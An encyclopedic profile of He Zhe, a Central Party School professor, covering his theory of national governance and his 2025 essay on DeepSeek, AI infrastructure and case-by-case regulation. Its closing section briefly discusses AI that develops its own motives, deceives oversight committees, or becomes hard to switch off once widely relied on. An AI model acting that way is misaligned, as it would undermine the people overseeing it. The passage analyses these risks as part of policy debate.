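# He Zhe: governance scholar at China's Central Party School

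## He Zhe's post at the Central Party School and research on national governance

He Zhe (何哲) is a professor at the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance) in Beijing, the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for training officials. Their field is national governance (国家治理), which He Zhe uses to mean the study of how the Party leads public institutions and orders relations among government, market and society. Within this field, He Zhe studies the effects of new information technology and has written on artificial intelligence. A 2025 author note in the journal *E-Government* lists He Zhe as a professor and doctoral supervisor in the school's Department of National Governance (国家治理教研部), which both teaches and does research. Chinese institutions list "doctoral supervisor" separately from the rank of professor.

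### The school and its professors

The Party founded the school in 1933 in Ruijin, in the southern province of Jiangxi, as the Marx School of Communism. It closed when the Red Army left on the Long March, reopened in the north-west in the winter of 1936, took its present name, and moved to Beijing after the Communists captured it in 1949. Since 1955 it has reported directly to the Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses. It closed again during the Cultural Revolution and reopened in 1977. Mao Zedong, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping all served as its president. Since June 2026 the president has been Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party.

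The Central Party School's second name, the National Academy of Governance, belonged to a separate school for government officials until 2018. In March of that year, during a reorganisation of Party and state bodies, the leadership merged the academy into the Central Party School but kept its name, an arrangement that Chinese officials describe as one institution with two names. Both names remain in use, as in the headline of a report by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), *Central Party School (National Academy of Governance) Holds Spring 2026 Graduation Ceremony*.

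The school has about 1,300 students, including officials of provincial and ministerial rank, county Party secretaries, heads of the largest state-owned companies and of centrally managed universities, and civil servants from Hong Kong and Macau. It also awards master's degrees and doctorates in the humanities and social sciences. About 2,700 other party schools rank below it, and it guides the staffing and basic textbooks of those in the provinces and counties.

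Professors at the school generally hold seminars on ideological and political questions, and do research and consulting for the central leadership. The author notes contain nothing on whether He Zhe has advised anyone in government or which courses He Zhe teaches.

The Party evidently trusts scholars in posts like He Zhe's to teach its officials, but their articles are not official policy. In 2008, when Xi Jinping was the school's president, a group of its researchers published a blueprint for political reform that included freedom of the press, and the Party did not take it up. Scholars there probably have less room to depart from the leadership's line now than they had then. In November 2013 the school announced a training programme on Xi's speeches, which 2,300 officials completed within a year. He Zhe's use of the language of Party documents is therefore little evidence of personal conviction,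 and He Zhe's own specific proposals are only weak evidence of what the government will do.

He Zhe's career before 2024 is mostly undocumented. He Zhe is listed in the same department in the author notes of 2024 and 2025, but only the 2025 note includes a rank. Neither note includes a degree, an earlier post or the date of a promotion, so it is unclear whether He Zhe came from another of the school's departments, such as public administration. The notes also don't list any books or earlier papers on the internet and digital government. The name is common in China, so a catalogue entry under 何哲 is not enough to credit a work to this author.

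### A theory of national governance

In *Building a Theory of Socialist National Governance with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era*, He Zhe (2024) argues that national governance has become a research subject and a discipline of its own. ("New era" is the Party's term for the years under Xi Jinping.) The paper appeared in the journal of the Tianjin Party School, one of the schools in the network below the central one. He Zhe says the field differs from political science, sociology, economics and public administration because its researchers look at problems from the standpoint of the nation, which they see as an actor with purposes, and because their work has the practical aim of serving the country's construction and development.

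Neither ground for the proposed discipline concerns method. An economist and a national governance scholar could study the same tax reform with the same data and differ only in whom they think the study is for. Economists and sociologists, by contrast, differ in their models and in what they count as an explanation.

He Zhe defines the field's core question as how the Party leads all the country's public institutions and keeps improving the relations between government, market and society, so as to raise living standards, strengthen the country and achieve national rejuvenation, the Party's term for restoring China's standing in the world. This wording takes as given the goals and the Party's leadership through public institutions, while the division of work among state, business and social groups can be adjusted. A scholar working on this question can find that the Party led badly in some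 case, or that the state took on work that companies would have done better. But because the question is how the Party leads, it leaves out whether some other arrangement of power would reach the same goals sooner.

He Zhe then sets five tasks for anyone who would build the theory:

- hold to the fundamental principles of Marxism on governing a state, including Marxism as the Party has adapted it to China and to the present;
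- carry forward what traditional Chinese thought has to offer on the subject;
- borrow the best results of other civilisations;
- keep dealing with the opportunities and challenges that new technology and new social conditions bring;
- keep solving the problems that come up in practice.

The first task is a constraint, and the next two concern where to look for ideas. The last two are open-ended because technology and practical problems keep changing. Only the first includes the word "fundamental", so Marxist principle would presumably prevail over a conflicting foreign idea. He Zhe's research falls under the fourth task.

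Much of this, including the Party-led framing, is common ground among Chinese scholars, though He Zhe's claim to a separate discipline is more distinctive. The vocabulary comes from the Party leadership. In October 2019 the Central Committee adopted a decision on modernising the country's "governance system and governance capacity", and Wang Shikai (2023), in *Contemporary China's View of National Governance*, begins from that document. Wang, a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, defines national governance as cooperative action by people and organisations in the state and in society, united by the Party's leadership. Wang puts more weight than He Zhe does on the capacity of the political system, which he treats as the means of turning institutional strengths into results. His definition of modern governance also includes democracy and the rule of law, which He Zhe's core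 question does not mention. Xin Ming, a professor in the School of Marxism at He Zhe's own institution, likewise makes Party leadership a requirement of good governance. In *The Chinese Communists' View of National Governance*, Xin adds that law and morality should work together and that one purpose of governing well is to gain an advantage over other countries.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the work of Chen Guoquan, a professor at Zhejiang University's School of Public Affairs. Chen works in public administration, one of the fields from which He Zhe wants to separate national governance, but his theory has the same national focus. In *Broad Government Theory*, Chen (2026) objects that Western political science counts legislatures, executives and courts as the state but places parties in society. He argues that in China the Party holds supreme power and commands the armed forces,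 so it has the character of a state even by the Western definition.

Chen then specifies which of China's 5.2 million Party organisations count as part of government, a point He Zhe's core question leaves open. An organisation counts if it in substance bears public responsibility, performs public functions and exercises public power, and if civil servants staff it. Party committees from the centre down to the township meet this test, but Party branches in companies, public institutions and social groups do not. Chen calls the qualifying committees, together with the organs named in the constitution, "broad government".

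He also admits that this body's two roles can conflict, because as a party it demands obedience to the centre and as a government it answers for the affairs of one locality. Chen thinks the Western split into legislative, executive and judicial branches cannot describe how power works in China, so he divides power by function instead, into deciding, carrying out and supervising. No function is tied permanently to one institution. For example, a city government carries out the province's decisions and makes decisions for the districts under it.

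A researcher can use Chen's definition to classify real organisations and debate the borderline ones. He Zhe's core question is harder to apply because it is broader, covering the market and society as well as the state. It is also hard to see why a new discipline is necessary if a scholar of public administration can study the Party within that field.

### The separation applied to one case

Chinese cities commonly offer services through a single website, where residents can register a business or settle a hospital bill without visiting an office. The *Plan for Advancing National Government Informatisation* (2021) reported a nationwide system of service platforms and local schemes with names like "at most one visit" and "approval without meeting". Patients could already settle some medical bills directly in a province other than their own. A government network linked 31 provincial-level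 regions and 122 central state bodies.

Huang Huang, a public administration scholar at Peking University, divides the Chinese state's use of computing into three policy stages in *Digital Government* (2020): government informatisation, e-government and digital government. He defines the third on two levels. Technically, the government uses digital tools to distribute information more efficiently. Organisationally, it uses digital infrastructure to give its departments new abilities, coordinate them and rebuild them. Applying this definition to the city website, a researcher could use records and interviews to check whether the health department's information reaches the insurance office without the patient carrying it there, and whether the departments have changed how they work or only put their old forms on a screen.

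A scholar who started from He Zhe's core question would want other things explained too. If two departments refused to share records, the scholar would look for the Party body with the authority to make them do so. The company that builds the website may end up holding data and skills that the city cannot replace, which shifts the balance between government and market. Neighbourhood committees that used to help old people with paperwork may lose that role or have more of this work to do. A website that suits one city may also fit badly with the national system, so that it benefits residents but not the country as a whole.

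Recent policy lends these concerns some support. *Research Report on the Development of Digital Government* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2025) describes a shift towards shared systems and central planning. It lists among the causes Party and state rules against "formalism at the fingertips", the box-ticking that government phone apps impose on local staff. A study limited to one city's departments and their users could record that the city had merged its apps without explaining why.

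Yet the academy, a state research institute for telecommunications, traced those rules without a theory of national governance. Huang also connects digital government with the modernisation of national governance, and he counts data governance among its subjects. Chinese scholars of public administration already cover much of what the new discipline would add. The remaining difference is that national governance scholars put the Party and the national interest ahead of the speed of the service.

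He Zhe's framework has no place for one question political scientists ask about the same website, which is whether digital services can make an authoritarian government more legitimate in the eyes of the public. Zhe Ren, a researcher at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies and a different person from He Zhe, investigates this in *The Double-edged Sword of Digital Governance in China*. Ren treats the public's acceptance of Party rule as something to explain, with better services as one possible cause, while He Zhe takes that rule as his starting point. Here political science and the new discipline do differ, and the difference limits what the new one can find out.

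### The project on information technology

The National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for social science research, funds He Zhe's work on technology through project 21BZZ041, "Research on the New Information Technology Revolution and the Transformation of the National Governance System". It is a "general project", the fund's ordinary grade, below its "key" and "major" projects. The award probably dates from 2021, judging by the numbers of the grants that Huang lists, such as 17BZZ091 for a general project and 17AZZ016 for a key project. The letters ZZ match the initials of *zhengzhi*, the Chinese for politics, and appear to mark the fund's political science list. If so, the state funds He Zhe's research under political science, one of the older disciplines from which He Zhe separates national governance, and on the same list as the work of a scholar of public administration.

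The title turns the fourth of the five tasks into a research programme on how the system of governance has to change as technology changes. Others at the school took up a version of this problem earlier. Researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism and propaganda, describe how the school's official newspaper, *Study Times*, devoted a theory section to the "social management" of an unruly internet. Chinese leaders and commentators have used that term routinely since about 2009. It expresses the belief that the Party can handle social change and division through new methods of management, without fundamental political reform. He Zhe's core question likewise allows the relations among government, market and society to change while the Party's leadership stays in place.

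He Zhe credited the project in the 2025 author note to an essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so he evidently counts artificial intelligence as part of the "new information technology revolution" that the fund agreed to support.

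## He Zhe's writings on artificial intelligence

He Zhe set out their views on artificial intelligence in a 2025 essay for *E-Government*, as part of a discussion among scholars about DeepSeek. Early that year DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap model about as capable as the best in the world.

He Zhe studied government and new information technology before turning to AI. Neither project 21BZZ041 nor the 2024 article on national governance has AI in its title. It is unclear when He Zhe first wrote about AI, or whether their views on it have changed.

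The essay fits the mood among China's leaders at the time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, they seemed surprised by their developers' success and gained confidence from it. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and promised to create and improve AI laws. He Zhe is similarly confident, expects AI to spread everywhere, and calls for new laws.

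He Zhe concludes that the many new Chinese large models (AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task) give China and other countries the technical basis for a society built on general-purpose AI. The Chinese term for general-purpose AI, 通用人工智能, is also the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", which in English often means a machine that equals people at almost any mental task. He Zhe's argument requires only broadly capable models that people and devices can connect to.

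### Access like an electricity grid

He Zhe predicts that people will get AI much as they now get electricity, through connections that are available everywhere, and calls this outcome efficient and almost inevitable. Households won't need their own models, on this view. As companies compete to supply the service, He Zhe expects the standards for connecting to it to converge, first among firms and eventually at the national level, creating a computing infrastructure with uniform specifications.

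The part about standards is plausible. A hospital that has written its software for one company's model can switch cheaply only if other companies accept the same format, so a new company that wants the hospital's business has a reason to copy the format already in use. DeepSeek, for example, made its service compatible with software written for OpenAI's. A market leader has the opposite incentive, because customers who can't easily leave will pay more, so the state may have to impose a standard.

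The comparison is weaker for what the connection delivers. A kettle works equally well on power from a dam or a coal plant, but two models can answer the same question differently, and sometimes a government wants them to. *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance*, from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Chinese regulation has made DeepSeek well suited to "public opinion guidance", the use of propaganda to bring the public into line with state policy. An office that replaced DeepSeek's model with a foreign one might keep the same connection and get different answers about politics.

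He Zhe can accept this, because the essay's standards apply to access and computing infrastructure and don't depend on all models being alike. But such standards only assure users that a model will respond when they connect to it. Users would need other rules, or their own tests, to find out whether its answers are accurate or politically slanted.

Unlike electricity, a large model connected to a robot can also select a course of action and carry it out. Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, argued in February 2025 that large models were becoming steadily more autonomous and that existing governance could no longer keep up. Investigators of a toaster fire check the toaster and the wiring, but if a robot dog knocks over a child, the fault could be in its motors or in the model controlling it, which may have been made by different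 companies.

It is also unclear whether everyone will use the grid. DeepSeek gives its models away for others to run on their own computers. In the same discussion in *E-Government*, Qiu Lin, who teaches psychology, communication and public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, predicts that government departments will run their own models and that everyone's phone will connect to a personal model with its own store of knowledge. Such models would be more like private generators. Many could still share a common format, but a supplier could not cut off a user who had a copy.

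### Brain interfaces, robots and a tree

He Zhe wants the state to regulate where people use general-purpose AI, as well as "connecting entities" (接入主体), meaning any person, robot, device or object linked to a model. The proposal makes sense if AI does become like a power grid. Once anyone can add intelligence to anything at little cost, a government that has approved a model still has to decide what may connect to it.

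In the essay, He Zhe considers it inevitable that people will connect themselves to large models through brain interfaces and wearable devices, and is sure that the public will accept humanoid robots that run on such models. He Zhe is more doubtful about connecting every digital device to these models, to the point where a robot dog or even a tree could talk with people and be cleverer than them. He Zhe writes that this would considerably challenge traditional ways of life and the existing social order.

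It is odd to worry more about the tree than about the brain interface. A tree can't move, and a visitor who dislikes what it says can walk away. A brain interface could give a company access to signals from someone's nervous system, and a person who relied on it for memory or speech would be seriously harmed if the service stopped. Humanoid robots are also more dangerous than trees, since they can lift things and open doors.

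He Zhe seems to rank the cases by how strange they are. People have long imagined talking machines in human form, and someone with a brain interface is still a person. A tree more intelligent than people upsets the usual ranking of humans, animals and plants. That may well matter to a scholar of social order, but strangeness is a poor guide to harm. The public might happily accept, for example, a humanoid robot that records everything in the house.

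Suppose a city park attached sensors and a loudspeaker to an old tree and connected them to a large model, so that visitors could ask about the tree's age or the birds in its branches. Someone would have to decide whether the system may record what children say, whether it may turn on the sprinklers in a drought, and who is responsible if it gives a visitor bad medical advice. Most of these questions would also come up with a talking lamp post, because they depend on what the model can hear and do, and hardly at all on the tree.

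The brain interface raises a problem that the other examples don't, because disconnecting it could take away an ability that a person depends on. Disconnecting a dangerous robot dog, which He Zhe also classes as a connecting entity, only removes a piece of equipment. The law would therefore have to give people with brain interfaces a right to object to being disconnected. He Zhe's call for rules on connecting entities is broad enough to include such protections, though the essay's conclusions don't mention any.

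### Whether case-by-case rules can keep up

For the new situations, He Zhe recommends caution and "one matter, one discussion" (一事一议), meaning that lawmakers should consider each case separately. *Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China* (2026), a later essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, gives this some support. It argues that people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat AI as one uniform thing and overlook differences in how far a technology has developed, what it can do and where people use it.

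That essay also proposes a general test. It splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, meaning ability, and 智, meaning something closer to judgement. It attributes many of the risks of AI to a mismatch between the two and argues that the law should fit both to the task. A robot dog might be strong enough to drag a child out of the road but unable to tell when it should. He Zhe's lawmakers could apply this test to both the robot dog and the tree, which would make their separate decisions more consistent.

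Without a test like this, lawmakers would have a great many decisions to make. The same robot dog can guard a warehouse or keep an old person company, and He Zhe wants rules for the setting as well as the entity. Ten kinds of entity in twenty settings would make 200 combinations. Lawmakers could group most of them together, but they might have to review a whole group again when a better model comes out. A permit for a robot dog that answers questions may not suit one that can plan an errand and go out to do it.

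Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives reasons in *Distributed AI Governance* (2025) to doubt that any central authority could manage this. Jiang argues that regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the people and organisations involved in them. Companies also have much stronger incentives to develop the technology than officials have to govern it, and central rules take a long time to make. Jiang mainly criticises universal regulation, which He Zhe's method avoids, but that method depends even more on the detailed knowledge of each use that, by Jiang's account, regulators lack.

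Jiang would leave much of the work to communities of companies and other groups that agree on common rules and use technical means to check that members follow them. Members would join and comply to protect their reputations, to keep up with competitors, or because their fellow engineers expect it. Different communities could have different rules. The state would still deal with AI that causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values. A makers' association could probably settle most questions about talking trees. It is less clear why a company would stay in a community whose rules cost it a lot of money. The incentives Jiang describes are also weakest where customers can't see the harm.

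Hu Dengfeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about speed. In *Adaptive Governance by Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they estimate that major technological changes used to happen about once a decade and now happen every three years, and they argue that command-and-control government is rigid and slow to respond. They propose flexible legislation and changes to how government is organised. The figures are slogans more than measurements, but the proposals could help He Zhe's approach. For example, if a rule on robot dogs expired after two years, lawmakers would at least have to look at the subject again.

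China has some experience with separate rules for separate uses. Its regulators have issued one set of measures for recommendation algorithms, another for synthetic media and a third for generative AI. The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, about nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is quick for a government, although regulators were responding to a product people already used.

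In *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from the possibility that the first AI accident will be a disaster, in which case a quick response would not be enough. He wants governments to prepare for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident with safety thresholds, worst-case plans and enough redundancy for a system to survive errors. He also wants AI systems to be more transparent, so that investigators can work out who was responsible for an accident. Weng works in a different department from He Zhe, and his approach is a useful corrective to theirs because a government can set a safety threshold before it knows which devices people will connect.

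He Zhe's own comparison with an electricity grid supports the same conclusion. Inspecting appliances one at a time would not protect a grid, because a fault at a power station can cut power to a whole region. If thousands of robots, phones and trees used the same model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, including those that lawmakers had approved separately. Case-by-case rules are reasonable for the social questions that trouble He Zhe about the robot dog and the tree, but the model behind them needs general rules that are applied before the devices are connected.

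China appears to have no general AI law yet. According to the June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century*, the government had stepped up its research on AI legislation and intended to go ahead with drafting.

### Machines that are cleverer than people

Qiu's essay is even more enthusiastic about DeepSeek than He Zhe's, but it contains the warning missing from He Zhe's conclusions. Qiu begins with reports that the southern city of Shenzhen had introduced 70 "AI civil servants" to draft documents, answer enquiries and identify violations of the law, and that they could do two days' work in two minutes. Qiu expects AI to eventually do most of the work of government, leaving a few officials to sit on ethics committees and step in when AI can't reach a decision.

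Qiu then warns against assuming that AI will always serve people, and compares this belief to the old idea that the sun and planets go round the Earth. Qiu argues that once AI is more intelligent than humans, it will develop motives of its own, and the ethics committees will have to make sure it keeps working for society.

Qiu doesn't explain why greater intelligence would produce new motives. A very capable system might keep pursuing the goal its developers gave it, which could still be dangerous if they chose the goal badly. A tax system designed to maximise revenue might harass people who owe nothing, even if it had no motives of its own. Qiu's warning is therefore reasonable even if the prediction about motives is wrong.

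The remedy is less convincing. Qiu would have AI run the tax system and monitor public spending while the government cuts the staff who understand this work. A small committee would then have to catch mistakes or deception by a system more intelligent than its members. In *Can machines do the work of civil servants?*, an English version for *China Daily*, Qiu (2025) drops the claim about AI's own motives and says only that it is "dangerously naïve" to expect AI always to act in humanity's interests. Qiu also gives the committees a more definite job, auditing AI systems, but they would still need enough independent expertise to do it.

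In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, David Daokui Li, a professor at Tsinghua, and the researcher Shuyu Wu go further than Qiu. They argue that people should treat AI as an emerging civilisation with which they must coexist, not merely as a technology to regulate. This differs sharply from He Zhe's comparison of AI to a grid, a utility that people connect to as they need it. But his comparison can fail even if AI isn't a civilisation, because a model can act in ways its users didn't ask for.

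He Zhe imagines machines cleverer than people, which is part of what makes the tree disturbing, but is concerned with how such machines would fit into everyday life and the social order. The essay's conclusions contain nothing about AI pursuing its own ends or escaping human control. He Zhe is not known to have replied to Qiu.

One reply, based on the grid, is that people could disconnect a model that misbehaved. This would probably work for a tree in a park. It would be much harder if hospitals, tax offices and people with brain interfaces all relied on the same model, because turning it off would hurt them too. People also couldn't disconnect a robot that carried its own copy of a model.
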